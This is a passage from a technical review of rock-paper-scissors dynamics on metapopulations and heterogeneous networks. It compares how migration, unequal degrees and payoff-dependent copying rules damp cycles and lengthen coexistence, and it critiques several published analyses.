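Individuals in a crowded habitat meet more opponents, so the local cycle runs at a speed proportional to density. Without migration, the middle habitat of the line would cycle twice as fast as the ends. Migration makes all three cycle at the same speed, with the middle slightly ahead in the cycle. This gap damps the oscillations, as it does between fast and slow nodes in a network of single individuals.

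The linearised equations show by how much. In a small oscillation, the strategies follow one another a third of a cycle apart. (Nagatani and colleagues give the phase difference as 3π/4, but for three interchangeable strategies it must be 2π/3.) One complex number can therefore describe the oscillation in a habitat, with its size as the amplitude and its angle as the stage of the cycle. Write M for the middle habitat and E for the two ends together. With all victory rates equal to 1,

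dM/dt = iω₁M − M + E

dE/dt = iω₂E − E + M

where ω₁ = 1/(2√3) = 0.289 and ω₂ = 1/(4√3) = 0.144 are the local speeds. The eigenvalues are

i(ω₁ + ω₂)/2 − 1 ± √(1 − (ω₁ − ω₂)²/4),

or −0.0026 + 0.217i and −1.9974 + 0.217i. Differences between the two ends die out at a rate of about 1, so the value −0.0026 determines how long a disturbance lasts. One cycle takes 2π/0.217, or about 29 time units, and leaves e^(−0.0026 × 29) = 0.93 of the disturbance. The loss is about 7% per cycle. If the local speeds were equal, the square root would be exactly 1 and there would be no loss at all.

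This damping is weak, so a disturbance takes about nine cycles to halve and about 61 to fall to 1% of its initial size. In a network of single individuals with degrees 4 and 8 and fixed invasion rates, it would fall to 1% in about eight cycles, even though the fast nodes there are also twice as fast as the slow ones. Damping is weaker on the line because each individual changes habitat about 29 times per cycle, which keeps the habitats nearly in step. The ends lag behind the middle by only about 1% of a cycle.

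Lowering rock's victory rate to 0.8 slows the whole cycle slightly, but the loss per cycle is still about 7%. In the four-habitat star, the centre holds half the population and each outer habitat holds a sixth. The centre's local speed is three times that of the outer habitats, and the loss doubles to about 14%.

Less migration would strengthen the damping, up to a point. The same equations for the line, with a different migration rate, give the following values.

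| Moves per individual per unit of time | Decay rate of a disturbance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00026 |
| 1 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 |
| 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 |

At a migration rate of 0.1 moves per unit of time, a disturbance shrinks by about 60% per cycle. Very frequent migration synchronises the habitats, so they effectively become one well-mixed population. If migration is very rare, the habitats cycle almost independently.

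The equations leave out chance, so they show whether a disturbance shrinks but not how long all three strategies survive in a finite population. Adding random contests to the linearised equations gives a rough estimate of the fluctuations. In a population of N at the original migration rate, random drift and damping balance when each strategy's share has a standard deviation of about 4/√N. This is a harmless 4 percentage points for 10,000 individuals, but 13 points for 1,000, where a strategy with an average share of 33% would often come close to extinction. On the line, unequal numbers of routes therefore protect coexistence only in fairly large populations, unless migration is slower.

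### Larger networks and other migration rates

*Stability analysis of the coexistence equilibrium of a balanced metapopulation model* (Rao, Muyinda and De Baets, 2021) proves the result for any number of connected habitats. The proof also covers more than three species, if they can all coexist at an equilibrium within a single habitat. Migration rates can differ between routes, but there must be an equilibrium at which migration along each route is equal in both directions. Habitats connected in a line always meet this condition. Three habitats connected in a triangle meet it if the product of the clockwise migration rates equals the product of the anticlockwise rates.

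Under these assumptions, exactly one equilibrium has all species present, and it has the same mixture of species in every habitat. This equilibrium is stable if the habitats' equilibrium densities differ, but if the densities are all equal, it is neutrally stable and the habitats end up cycling in step.

The proof uses a quantity that plays the same role as the product of the shares in a well-mixed population:

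V = −Σ x* ln(x/x*)

Here x is the density of one species in one habitat, x* is its equilibrium value, and the sum covers every species in every habitat. V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Contests within a habitat leave V unchanged. Migration lowers V whenever a species' ratio x/x* differs between two connected habitats.

V can therefore stop falling only if the habitats' mixtures are the same and remain so. Habitats with unequal densities cannot stay matched while they cycle, because their mixtures change at different speeds. V then stays constant only at the equilibrium. Habitats with equal densities can go round the same loop together, with V constant.

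Rao and colleagues prove that the equilibrium attracts nearby states, and that it attracts all other states if no species dies out. This condition is unnecessary, because their function V never increases and would become infinite if a species vanished from any habitat. In these equations, coexistence is therefore stable even after a large disturbance, whereas the corresponding argument for degree classes covers only small disturbances.

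The proof also shows that the number of routes matters only through its effect on density. Rao and colleagues describe a line where every route carries migrants at the same rate per individual in both directions. Individuals in the middle habitat leave twice as often as those at the ends because they have two routes. This prevents crowding there, so each habitat holds a third of the population and the cycles never die out. In another example, a triangle has unequal migration rates that put 20% of the population in one habitat and 40% in each of the others. Every habitat has two routes, but the oscillations are still damped, by about 5% per cycle according to the linearised equations.

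Which rule is more realistic depends on how animals or seeds move. If individuals leave at a fixed rate and then choose a route, well-connected habitats become more densely populated and the network stabilises coexistence. If each route has its own fixed rate, as with pipes of equal width between tanks, densities are equal on every network and unequal numbers of neighbours provide no damping.

Crowding matters only because it makes contests more frequent. If individuals fought equally often in every habitat, the local cycles would all run at the same speed and the damping would disappear. In *Dispersal network heterogeneity affects ecosystem stability in rock-paper-scissors tournaments*, each site holds one individual, so there is no crowding and this kind of damping cannot occur.

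Local speeds can also differ for reasons unrelated to the network, such as unequal victory rates. Nagatani, Tainaka and Ichinose (2018), in *Metapopulation model of rock-scissors-paper game*, report stable coexistence on two and three habitats when victory rates vary between them, and neutral cycles when they do not. If two equally crowded habitats had victory rates of 1 and 1/2, their linearised equations would be exactly those of the line, with the same 7% loss per cycle. Halving all victory rates in the middle habitat of the line would cancel the effect of the network, giving the three habitats the same speed and restoring the neutral cycles.

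### Habitats with different payoffs

All these results are for a game that is neutral within each habitat. Schreiber and Killingback (2013), in *Spatial heterogeneity promotes coexistence of rock–paper–scissors metacommunities*, study a game in which a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it. The mix of strategies in an isolated habitat then spirals towards the edge of the triangle of possible mixtures, and the habitat loses strategies. The habitats differ in their payoffs but not in crowding, because every habitat is always full. In the simulations, all 30 habitats are equally connected.

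Each individual starts with a basic payoff, and a win adds b while a loss subtracts c. Individuals die at a constant rate, and offspring fill the vacant sites in proportion to their parents' payoffs. A fraction d of the offspring move to another habitat before filling a site.

Schreiber and Killingback derive a condition for coexistence from how rare strategies grow or decline. A rare strategy grows at its invasion rate when the strategy it beats holds every habitat, and declines at its exclusion rate when the strategy that beats it holds every habitat. All three strategies persist if the product of the three invasion rates exceeds the product of the three exclusion rates.

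In an isolated habitat, invasion rates are proportional to the benefits b and exclusion rates to the costs c, so strategies coexist only if the product of the benefits exceeds the product of the costs. If few offspring move between connected habitats, a rare strategy's growth soon depends on the habitat where it grows fastest, and its decline on the habitat where it declines most slowly. Coexistence then requires the largest benefits across the habitats to have a larger product than the smallest costs. If offspring scatter evenly, the average benefits must have a larger product than the average costs.

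In one set of simulations, the cost c rises in equal steps from 1 in the first habitat to 1.97 in the last, and the benefit b is always 85% of c. No habitat could keep all three strategies on its own. With little dispersal, coexistence is possible because the largest benefit, 1.67, exceeds the smallest cost, 1. With complete mixing, it is impossible because the average benefit, 1.26, is below the average cost, 1.48. In the simulations, the strategies coexisted at a dispersal of d = 0.005 but not at d = 0.5. Solving the condition for these payoffs gives a threshold of about d = 0.2.

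The strategies coexist when the dispersal rate is below the threshold. At low rates, the habitats cycle out of step, so each strategy is common in some habitats while it is rare in others. At intermediate rates, the oscillations almost disappear and each strategy stays near one third in every habitat. Above the threshold, the habitats cycle in step and all but one strategy eventually disappear.

Unequal speeds probably contribute to this stability. Larger payoffs make the local cycle faster, so the last habitat would cycle about twice as fast as the first, a difference similar to that between the middle and the ends of the line. However, the damping must be stronger here, because with b at 85% of c, a small disturbance in an isolated habitat grows by about a third per cycle, far more than the 7% that the line removes at a migration rate of 1. A locally unstable game can therefore be stabilized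 only if the habitats differ greatly and dispersal is limited.

The limit on dispersal disappears if each strategy has its own favourable habitats and the benefit of winning there is large enough. In another set of simulations, a loss lowers a strategy's payoff by 1 in every habitat, while a win raises it only in the strategy's ten favourable habitats and adds nothing in the other 20. With complete mixing, coexistence requires the average benefit of a win to exceed 1, so the benefit in favourable habitats must exceed 3. When it was 4, all three strategies persisted at every dispersal rate, and more dispersal made their shares steadier. When it was between 1 and 3, they persisted only if dispersal was low enough.

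## Payoff-dependent copying under the Moran and local update rules

With fixed invasion rates, a predator replaces its prey at the same rate regardless of their other neighbours. Masuda objected that players in a game add up their payoffs from all their opponents before any copying takes place, so whether one neighbour replaces another also depends on the other opponents each faces. For example, a rock node can replace a neighbouring paper node that is losing to three scissors neighbours.

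Schütt and Claussen tested whether unequal degrees still protect coexistence when copying depends on payoffs. They measured the mean extinction time on seven types of network under two closely related rules, the Moran rule and the local update rule. (A third rule, which they also tried, gave very different results.)

### How the two rules work

Under both rules, the simulation picks a random node, the parent, and then one of its neighbours at random. The neighbour adopts the parent's strategy with a probability that depends on averaged payoffs, meaning each node's total payoff divided by its degree. For example, a rock node with two scissors neighbours, one paper neighbour and one rock neighbour has an averaged payoff of (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25.

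Under the local update rule, the probability is

1/2 + w(π_i − π_j)/4,

where π_i is the parent's averaged payoff, π_j is the neighbour's and w is the selection strength. The 4 is twice the largest possible difference between two payoffs. If both nodes earn the same, the parent succeeds half the time. With w = 0.5, a parent that is ahead by 1 succeeds in 62.5% of attempts, and one that is behind by 1 still succeeds in 37.5%. With w = 0.05, the figures are 51% and 49%, so almost every attempt is a coin toss.

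The Moran rule compares the parent with the average payoff ⟨π⟩ of all its neighbours instead of with the one it may replace:

1/2 × (1 − w + wπ_i)/(1 − w + w⟨π⟩).

With w = 0.4 and ⟨π⟩ = 0, a parent with the highest possible payoff succeeds in 83% of attempts and one with the lowest in 17%. On a network, the formula can exceed 1. For example, it gives 2.5 if the parent earns 1 and all its neighbours earn −1, and a simulation can only treat this as certain copying. The original Moran process picks parents in proportion to their fitness. Schütt and Claussen pick them at random and let some attempts fail, which is quicker to compute and, they argue, changes only the time scale.

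For small payoff differences, the Moran rule with selection strength w acts like the local update rule with selection strength w/(1 − w). A selection strength of 0.4 under the Moran rule therefore corresponds to 0.67 under the local update rule.

A node of degree k is the neighbour in about k/m attempts per sweep, where m is the mean degree. If half the nodes have degree 4 and half have degree 8, this is 0.67 attempts for the degree-4 nodes and 1.33 for the degree-8 nodes. Every node is the parent once per sweep on average, whatever its degree. Hubs therefore lose their strategy more often than other nodes but don't pass it on more often. In Masuda and Konno's model, hubs do both more often.

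Averaging the payoffs also means that hubs earn no more than other nodes on average. A rock player expects the same payoff at every degree, because a random neighbour is equally likely to play scissors or paper. Degree changes only how much the payoff varies. A node with a single neighbour always earns −1, 0 or 1, while the payoff of a node with 50 neighbours stays close to the average. Under these rules, degree therefore mainly affects how often a node changes strategy.

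### Extinction times on seven types of network

Schütt and Claussen used networks with mean degrees of 4 and 8 and up to about 1,000 nodes. They ran each network with weak selection (w = 0.05) and strong selection (w = 0.40 for the Moran rule and 0.50 for local update).

The extinction time stayed close to the well-mixed baseline of 0.54 N² steps on every network when selection was weak, but varied greatly between networks when selection was strong.

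The extinction time grew exponentially with N on Erdős-Rényi graphs and Barabási-Albert networks, with the strongest effect on the latter. Extinction came somewhat sooner in the control network, which has the same degrees but otherwise random wiring, but the difference was negligible compared with the gap between scale-free and regular networks. The degree distribution therefore accounts for most of the effect, and the way hubs link to one another contributes little.

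The square lattice also delayed extinction, but the delay was roughly an order of magnitude smaller than on the Erdős-Rényi and scale-free networks. Every node in the lattice has the same number of neighbours, so something other than unequal degrees must cause this delay. Schütt and Claussen suggest that the cause is the long distances between nodes.

On random regular graphs, extinction came slightly sooner than in a well-mixed population, and the time to extinction grew more slowly than N². Random links alone therefore don't protect coexistence under payoff-dependent copying. The same is true under fixed invasion rates at higher degrees.

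The Watts-Strogatz and Gaussian networks also shortened the extinction time slightly, although their degrees are not all equal. A small spread of degrees was evidently not enough to prevent this. In Masuda and Konno's theory, by contrast, any spread makes the equilibrium stable, but the theory leaves out whatever hastens extinction on random regular graphs.

Both rules ranked the networks in the same order. The effects were weaker under local update, even though w was slightly larger there, because effective selection after converting between the rules was 0.5, compared with 0.67 in the Moran simulations.

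### Why selection strength matters on a network

In a well-mixed population, the extinction time of the zero-sum game doesn't depend on w. The degree-class method explains why w matters on networks. The formulas below are an unpublished calculation for the local update rule.

As before, a_k is rock's excess over one third among nodes of degree k, and B and C are the excesses of paper and scissors among random neighbours. The average of a_k over all nodes is ā. When a node is up for replacement, its parent is equally likely to be any node in the network, because hubs have more neighbours but pick each of them less often. For small disturbances,

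da_k/dt = (k/m) [(ā − a_k)/2 + (w/6)(C − B)],

with time in sweeps. The first term comes from copying that would occur even without payoff differences. It pulls every degree class towards the population average. The second term comes from selection and drives the cycle. Both are proportional to k, so well-connected nodes respond faster and run ahead of the rest.

Write h = m/k for the slowness of a node compared with one of average degree. If selection is weak, the classes stay close together and the population cycles at an angular frequency of

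F = w/(2√3 × mean of h).

Expanding to the next order in w gives the rate at which a disturbance shrinks:

damping rate = 2F² × (mean of h² / mean of h − 1).

The bracket is zero if all degrees are equal and positive otherwise. If half the nodes have degree 4 and half have degree 8, h is 1.5 for the degree-4 nodes and 0.75 for the degree-8 nodes, so its mean is 1.125 and the mean of its square is 1.406. With w = 0.5, F is 0.128 radians per sweep and the damping rate is 0.0082 per sweep. Solving the equations without the weak-selection approximation gives a damping rate of 0.0080, so the short formula is accurate here.

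| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps per cycle | 48 | 490 |
| Size of a disturbance after one cycle | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Sweeps until a disturbance falls to 37% | about 120 | about 12,000 |

With fixed invasion rates, a disturbance on the same network shrinks to 0.55 of its size each cycle, so strong payoff-dependent selection damps disturbances in the same way but somewhat less strongly.

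The damping rate is proportional to w² because selection acts twice, first separating the degree classes and then damping the cycle through the lag between them. Copying that occurs regardless of payoff differences keeps pulling the classes back together at a rate that doesn't depend on w. With w = 0.5, the degree-8 nodes run about 3% of a cycle ahead of the degree-4 nodes, compared with about 10% under fixed invasion rates. With w = 0.05, the lead is about 0.3%. A smaller w also slows the cycle, so a tenfold reduction in w weakens the damping a hundredfold.

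Random drift doesn't slow down in the same way. By Schütt and Claussen's baseline, a well-mixed population of 1,000 loses a strategy after about 540 sweeps, regardless of w. Damping can delay this loss if it takes 120 sweeps, but 12,000 sweeps is far too slow.

### Weak selection in larger populations

Schütt and Claussen attribute the flat results at w = 0.05 to every copying probability being close to one half, which leaves the population with no tendency to move in any direction. This is exactly true only at w = 0. At any other value, unequal degrees still cause damping, which should be visible in a large enough population.

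A population ten times as large drifts ten times as slowly per sweep, so the balance between damping and chance depends on w²N. By this estimate, 1,000 nodes with w = 0.05 are no better protected than 10 nodes with w = 0.5, and it would take 100,000 nodes under weak selection to match the protection of 1,000 under strong selection. The flat lines show that weak selection gives little protection in populations of up to 1,000, but they are not evidence that the extinction time would stay proportional to N² in much larger ones.

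The picking rule also changes how strongly chance affects the population. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) analyses the same rule without selection, under the name "invasion process". In the degree-class approximation, the population drifts as slowly as a well-mixed one with N × (mean of h) members. The mean of h is about 1.35 for an Erdős-Rényi graph with a mean degree of 4 and 1.48 for a large Barabási-Albert network. Unequal degrees therefore lengthen coexistence even without selection, by up to about half in these cases. This increase is easy to miss on a logarithmic scale that also shows exponential growth, so it is compatible with the small differences between networks under weak selection.

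The effective population size depends on whether the simulation picks the parent or the node to be replaced first. If it picks the node to be replaced and then a neighbour as the parent, as in the standard voter model, the effective size is N m²/(mean of k²). Unequal degrees then speed up the drift by the same factor as under random death with competition for the vacant site. On a scale-free network whose degree distribution falls off as k^(−3), the effective size grows only as N/log N under this order, but in proportion to N if the parent is picked first.

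Under a parent-first rule, a hub's current strategy has little influence on the long-term composition of the population because other nodes overwrite it so often. *Conservation laws for voter-like models on directed networks* (2009) finds a weighted average of the nodes' states that neutral copying leaves unchanged on average. Under the parent-first rule, on an undirected network without degree correlations, each node's weight is inversely proportional to its degree, so a node with two neighbours has 25 times the weight of one with 50.

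Combining the two effects gives a rough estimate of the fluctuations in a finite population. Damping and random drift balance when each strategy's share has a standard deviation of

1/(3√(N × mean of h × damping rate)).

For 1,000 nodes with degrees 4 and 8 and w = 0.5, the standard deviation of a strategy's share is about 11 percentage points. To die out, a strategy would have to fall three standard deviations below its average of 33%, which is unusual but not extremely rare. With 4,000 nodes, the standard deviation would be 5.5 points, and extinction would take a fall of six standard deviations. Damping therefore makes the extinction time grow exponentially with the number of nodes rather than proportionally. For w = 0.05 and 1,000 nodes, the formula gives more than 100 points, which means that a strategy disappears long before the two effects can balance.

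### Unequal copying speeds compared with unequal degrees

Masuda's proof for unequal copying speeds is the closest published result. It requires that players sometimes copy others who are doing no better. The local update rule meets this condition because a player copies a parent with an equal payoff with probability one half.

In a well-mixed population, everyone earns payoffs against the same average opponent. On a network, a random neighbour is more likely than a random player to be a hub. Hubs are ahead in the cycle, so payoffs reflect a slightly later stage than the population as a whole has reached. This effect, which Masuda's model lacks, makes players start to switch away from a common strategy a little earlier, before it has peaked.

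The bracket in the damping formula therefore has two parts. If payoffs came from average opponents, it would contain only the first, the variance of h divided by its mean. The extra influence of hubs on payoffs adds the second, the mean of h minus 1. For degrees 4 and 8, both parts are 0.125, so unequal speeds and the choice of opponents contribute equally. With fixed invasion rates, the extra influence of fast nodes instead weakens the damping. In that case hubs also spread their own strategy more often, whereas under the local update rule they only affect their neighbours' payoffs.

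### Where the calculation fails

The formula explains why selection strength matters, but it doesn't reproduce the ranking of the networks. The table compares the damping rate per sweep for w = 0.5, calculated from the degree distributions of large networks, with the outcome under strong selection.

| Network | Damping at mean degree 4 | Damping at mean degree 8 | Simulated extinction time |
|---|---|---|---|
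| Random regular | 0 | 0 | slightly below the baseline |
| Watts-Strogatz | 0.005 | 0.002 | slightly below the baseline |
| Gaussian | 0.015 | 0.019 | slightly below the baseline |
| Erdős-Rényi | 0.022 | 0.016 | grows exponentially |
| Barabási-Albert | 0.014 | 0.013 | grows exponentially, with the strongest effect |

The formula gives the most weight to nodes with few neighbours, because h is large for them and close to zero for hubs. About 8% of the nodes in a connected Erdős-Rényi graph with a mean degree of 4 have a single neighbour, and their slowness adds a lot to the damping. A Barabási-Albert network with the same mean degree has no nodes with fewer than two neighbours, and its hubs contribute little. The formula therefore predicts that the strategies will survive less well on the Barabási-Albert network than on the Erdős-Rényi graph, but they survive better. Slower random drift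 on the Barabási-Albert network explains only part of this discrepancy.

Part of the discrepancy could come from Schütt and Claussen's printed recipe for Erdős-Rényi graphs, which doubles the number of links. If the simulations followed it, the graphs had mean degrees of 8 and 16, twice the labelled values, and their numbers of neighbours were less unequal than those labels imply. Their calculated damping would then be 0.016 and 0.006, and the damping on the scale-free networks would be about the same in the first case and much stronger in the second. However, the doubling may be a misprint that did not affect the simulations.

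The Gaussian networks are a bigger problem. Schütt and Claussen describe the degree heterogeneity of these networks as small, but the standard deviation is a third of the mean, practically the same as the 35% for an Erdős-Rényi graph with a mean degree of 8. Neither the spread of degrees nor the damping formula explains why one network would shorten coexistence and the other greatly prolong it at this density.

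Similarity between neighbours probably affects the extinction time, but the degree-class method ignores it. On random regular graphs, the method predicts an extinction time proportional to N², but under strong selection the simulated time grows more slowly than this. Something pushes the population outwards, towards the loss of a strategy, as can also happen under fixed invasion rates.

A better approximation for weak selection doesn't contain this push either. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, gives the pair approximation for a related rule in which parents reproduce in proportion to fitness and replace a random neighbour. When all nodes have degree k, strategy i behaves as if its payoff against strategy j were larger by

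(π_ii + π_ij − π_ji − π_jj)/(k − 2),

where π_ij is now an entry of the payoff matrix. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, π_ii and π_jj are zero and π_ji = −π_ij, so the correction is 2π_ij/(k − 2). Every payoff is multiplied by k/(k − 2), which is 2 for four neighbours and 1.33 for eight. The population cycles faster, but the cycles stay neutral.

The outward push must therefore come from higher-order terms in the selection strength w. If the push is proportional to w², like the damping, stronger selection doesn't change their relative size, but it makes the larger effect on a given network more visible. This fits the finding that strong selection lengthens coexistence on some networks and shortens it on others.

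The push may also differ between networks. Two linked nodes are less likely to share a strategy when they have many other neighbours, so the approximation should be better where hubs are common. In a Barabási-Albert network of 1,000 nodes with a mean degree of 4, a random neighbour has about 11 neighbours of its own, compared with 5 in an Erdős-Rényi graph and 4.4 in a Gaussian network. A weaker push could explain why the scale-free network does best despite its modest damping, but nobody seems to have tested this.

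Cassese also treats unequal degrees, using networks made of large communities with few links between them. All nodes in a community have the same degree. The correction to the payoffs is then a weighted average over the communities. For the zero-sum game, this again multiplies every payoff by the same number, so it predicts neutral cycles even though the degrees differ. This is consistent with the damping formula, which gives zero damping at first order in w, the highest order Cassese's equation includes. The equation also tracks only the overall share of each strategy, so it cannot represent a lag between degree classes.

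### Schütt and Claussen's own stability condition

Schütt and Claussen support their simulations with a degree-class theory for two degrees. They conclude that the equilibrium is certain to be stable if

0.5 ≤ p < (k_max + k_min)/(k_max + k_min + 3k_max²/m),

where k_max and k_min are the two degrees and p is the share of nodes with one of them. They state that if both degrees are equally frequent and one of them is 4, the other must be at least 7.

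In the preprint, this condition can never hold, because p must be at least 0.5 and the right-hand side cannot exceed 2/5. This bound follows because the mean degree m is at most k_max, which makes the last term in the denominator at least 3k_max, and the sum k_max + k_min is at most 2k_max. For degrees 4 and 7 in equal shares, the right-hand side is 11/(11 + 26.7) = 0.29. It gets smaller as the two degrees move apart, so the condition comes closest to holding when the degrees are equal, in which case the equilibrium is only neutrally stable.

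The equations behind the condition contain a separate error. They express the number of nodes of a given degree that change strategy as a fraction of the whole population, but use it as if it were a fraction of the nodes with that degree. Dividing by those nodes' share of the population would correct this. Suppose all nodes have degree 6, and 80% of them carry one label and 20% another. The labels do not affect the game, so the cycles should be neutral. But in the printed equations for small disturbances, the larger group changes four times as fast as the smaller one, and the cycles are damped.

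The same equations also give the wrong speed for the cycle. When every node has the same degree, the frequency under local update should be w/(2√3), but the equations give w/6, too low by a factor of √3. This error would arise from varying the share of rock or paper while holding scissors constant, even though the three shares must add up to one.

Most of the qualitative conclusions still hold. When both classes are the same size, leaving out the division only halves all the rates, so it cannot turn damping into growth. Schütt and Claussen also calculated the growth rates numerically and found the equilibrium stable for nearly all combinations, except when the degrees are equal or there is only one class. The corrected equations confirm this for weak selection, since they give a positive damping rate whenever the degrees differ.

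They also report that damping is strongest when both degrees are about equally common. The corrected formula roughly agrees: for degrees 4 and 8, damping peaks when about 40% of nodes have degree 4. But the theory doesn't explain, as they claim, why scale-free networks do better than Erdős-Rényi graphs, which in turn do better than Gaussian ones. A calculation for two degrees is weak evidence about a whole degree distribution, and the corrected formula gives a different order.

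The evidence that payoff-dependent copying can protect coexistence on heterogeneous networks therefore comes mainly from the simulations. The theory supports only the narrower claim that unequal degrees damp the cycle and that this damping increases steeply with selection strength.

### Later work on payoff-dependent copying

No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison of extinction times under these two rules. Two of the network studies listed in Szolnoki and colleagues' 2014 review, one by Rulquin and Arenzon and one by Zhang and colleagues, use fixed rates instead of payoffs. More recent work, such as *Dispersal network heterogeneity affects ecosystem stability in rock-paper-scissors tournaments*, varies the network's degrees but also lets the stronger species win each contest.

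Masuda's simulations of fast and slow players are the closest to independent support, but they do not include a network, so they cannot show whether the outward push on sparse networks would cancel the benefit.

A useful replication would keep the local update rule and a mean degree of 8 and vary only the spread of degrees, as Masuda and Konno did with fixed invasion rates. If a Gaussian network and an Erdős-Rényi graph with nearly equal spreads still gave opposite results, something other than degree heterogeneity would have to explain the difference. The existing simulations used only two values of w for each rule, which is too few to establish whether the exponential growth rate increases as w². Running the scale-free networks at several values of w would test this.

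## Imitating better-off neighbours with summed or averaged payoffs

Strong selection on networks with unequal degrees prolongs coexistence under the Moran and local update rules. Schütt and Claussen also tried a third copying rule, under which this effect disappeared. They adapted the rule from a study of cooperation, *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007), which used it to compare two ways of counting a player's payoff.

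At each step, the simulation picks a random node and then one of its neighbours at random. The first node copies the neighbour only if the neighbour earns more. What a node earns depends on a parameter a between 0 and 1:

payoff = a × (total over all links) + (1 − a) × (total/degree)

The payoff is averaged over neighbours at a = 0 and summed at a = 1. A rock node with three scissors neighbours and one paper neighbour has a total of 2, so it earns 0.5 at a = 0 and 2 at a = 1.

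If the neighbour does earn more, the probability of copying is

(neighbour's payoff − own payoff)/(2(1 + a(k_max − 1))),

where k_max is the larger of the two degrees. The denominator keeps the probability from exceeding 1. It equals 2 for averaged payoffs and 2k_max for summed ones. A node with an averaged payoff of −0.25 copies a neighbour earning 0.5 in 37.5% of attempts, but the better-off node never copies the other. Under the local update rule with w = 0.5, it would still do so in 41% of attempts.

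### Hubs and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, players either cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two cooperators earn more than two defectors. In a well-mixed population, cooperators die out. Szolnoki and colleagues simulated the game on scale-free networks with a mean degree of 4 and at least 5,000 nodes. In their version, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b (between 1 and 2) against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0.

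With summed payoffs, cooperators predominated over the whole range of b. Cooperation declined steadily as a fell towards 0. With averaged payoffs, cooperators almost died out once b exceeded 1.2, much as they do on networks where every node has the same number of neighbours.

Summed payoffs favour cooperation. A hub collects from many neighbours, whose own totals are small, so they copy it. A cooperating hub ends up surrounded by cooperators, who keep its payoff high, while a defecting hub ends up surrounded by defectors, from whom it earns nothing. When two such hubs compare payoffs, the defector usually copies the cooperator, and its neighbours soon switch as well. In one run with b = 1.5, the last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 sweeps, and cooperation rose sharply soon afterwards.

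With summed payoffs, nodes of medium and high degree practically never changed strategy in the simulations. With averaged payoffs, hubs changed often, and only nodes with few neighbours passed on their strategies. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, saw the same reversal in populations that began as all defectors, with cooperators arising by mutation. With averaged payoffs, strategies spread only from lower-degree to higher-degree nodes. They also found that the choice between summing and averaging mattered less on denser networks, because a higher mean degree reduced cooperation with summed payoffs and increased it with averaged ones.

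*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2013) works out the simplest case, a star with one hub and N leaves. A cooperator gives up c to provide its partner with a benefit b. With summed payoffs, a cooperating leaf loses c and the hub gains b. Averaging leaves the leaf's loss at c but reduces the hub's gain to b/N. If b = 5, c = 1 and N = 100, the leaf with averaging gives up 1 to raise the hub's payoff by 0.05.

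They assume weak selection and a rule under which a random player is more likely to copy a neighbour with a higher payoff. On a very large star, selection then favours cooperation if payoffs are summed and b exceeds 3c, but never if payoffs are averaged.

Maciejewski and colleagues prefer summed payoffs for comparing networks, because averaging makes the hub and the leaves play different games. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009) gives reasons to average. Someone with many contacts may meet each of them less often, and contacts may take effort to maintain. When all degrees are equal, choosing between sums and averages only changes the selection strength. Dubey and Chakraborty, for instance, sum payoffs on random regular graphs, which multiplies every payoff difference by about the same factor.

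### Why summing does not favour hubs in rock-paper-scissors

A rock hub whose neighbours are equally likely to play each of the three strategies has an expected payoff of zero, whether it has 4 neighbours or 100. Each link contributes −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the payoff from one link has a variance of 2/3. The summed payoff over k links has a standard deviation of √(2k/3), and the averaged payoff has a standard deviation of √(2/(3k)).

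| Degree | Expected payoff | Standard deviation, summed | Standard deviation, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0 | 8.2 | 0.08 |

Summing therefore makes a hub's gains and losses larger but does not raise its average payoff. Rock-paper-scissors also lacks the feedback that protects cooperating hubs. A rock hub gains by beating scissors neighbours, but each neighbour that copies it turns a win into a tie. If all its neighbours copy it, the hub earns nothing, and a single paper neighbour then makes its payoff negative.

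This lack of an advantage depends on the zero-sum payoffs. Luthi and colleagues show that adding a constant to every payoff changes the dynamics if payoffs are summed and degrees differ, but not if payoffs are averaged or the population is well mixed. Suppose a win earns 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0. A node of degree 4 then has an expected total of 4, and a hub of degree 100 has an expected total of 100, with the same standard deviations as before. The hub would almost never copy a degree-4 neighbour, but the neighbour would copy the hub in nearly half of its attempts, whatever the hub plays. Schütt and Claussen's results for summed payoffs may therefore not hold for other payoff matrices, even those equivalent to the zero-sum matrix in a well-mixed population.

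### Extinction times

Schütt and Claussen measured extinction times with averaged and with summed payoffs, using the same network types and mean degrees (4 and 8) as before. On every type except the square lattice, extinction time grew more slowly than N², with only small differences between the types. On the lattice, it grew exponentially.

Random and scale-free networks, which had protected coexistence best under the other two rules, thus lost their advantage. Only the lattice, which had protected it much less under those rules, now kept all three strategies for very long.

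This rule has no well-mixed baseline of its own, because on a complete graph with equal shares every node has a payoff of zero. No node has a better-off neighbour, so the population never changes. Schütt and Claussen therefore compare the results with the N² growth under the other two rules.

The parameter a had a small effect. It made no difference when all nodes had the same degree k, because the payoffs and the denominator then both contain the factor 1 + a(k − 1), which cancels. On networks with very unequal degrees, the strategies survived longer as a increased.

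### The payoffs are not the cause

Averaging payoffs does not by itself explain why the imitation rule removes the benefit of unequal degrees. The Moran and local update rules also use averaged payoffs, and at a = 0 all three rules give each node exactly the same payoff, yet only the imitation rule removes the benefit. Schütt and Claussen's abstract seems to attribute the change to how payoffs are counted, since they write that the effect of the network can be reversed "in a process using effective payoffs". Szolnoki and colleagues use "effective" for averaged payoffs.

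Summed payoffs cannot be the cause either, because they lengthen survival on these networks. If "effective" refers to the whole formula with the parameter a, the same objection applies, because the benefit is missing at both ends of the range.

Selection is also strong enough to have an effect. In the mean-field approximation with averaged payoffs, one small cycle takes about 22 sweeps, as it would under the local update rule at its maximum selection strength of 1. Schütt and Claussen saw exponential growth under that rule at a selection strength of 0.5.

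The third rule also differs from the local update rule because the simulation picks the node that may be replaced before picking the parent, and nodes never copy worse-off neighbours.

### Which node the simulation picks first

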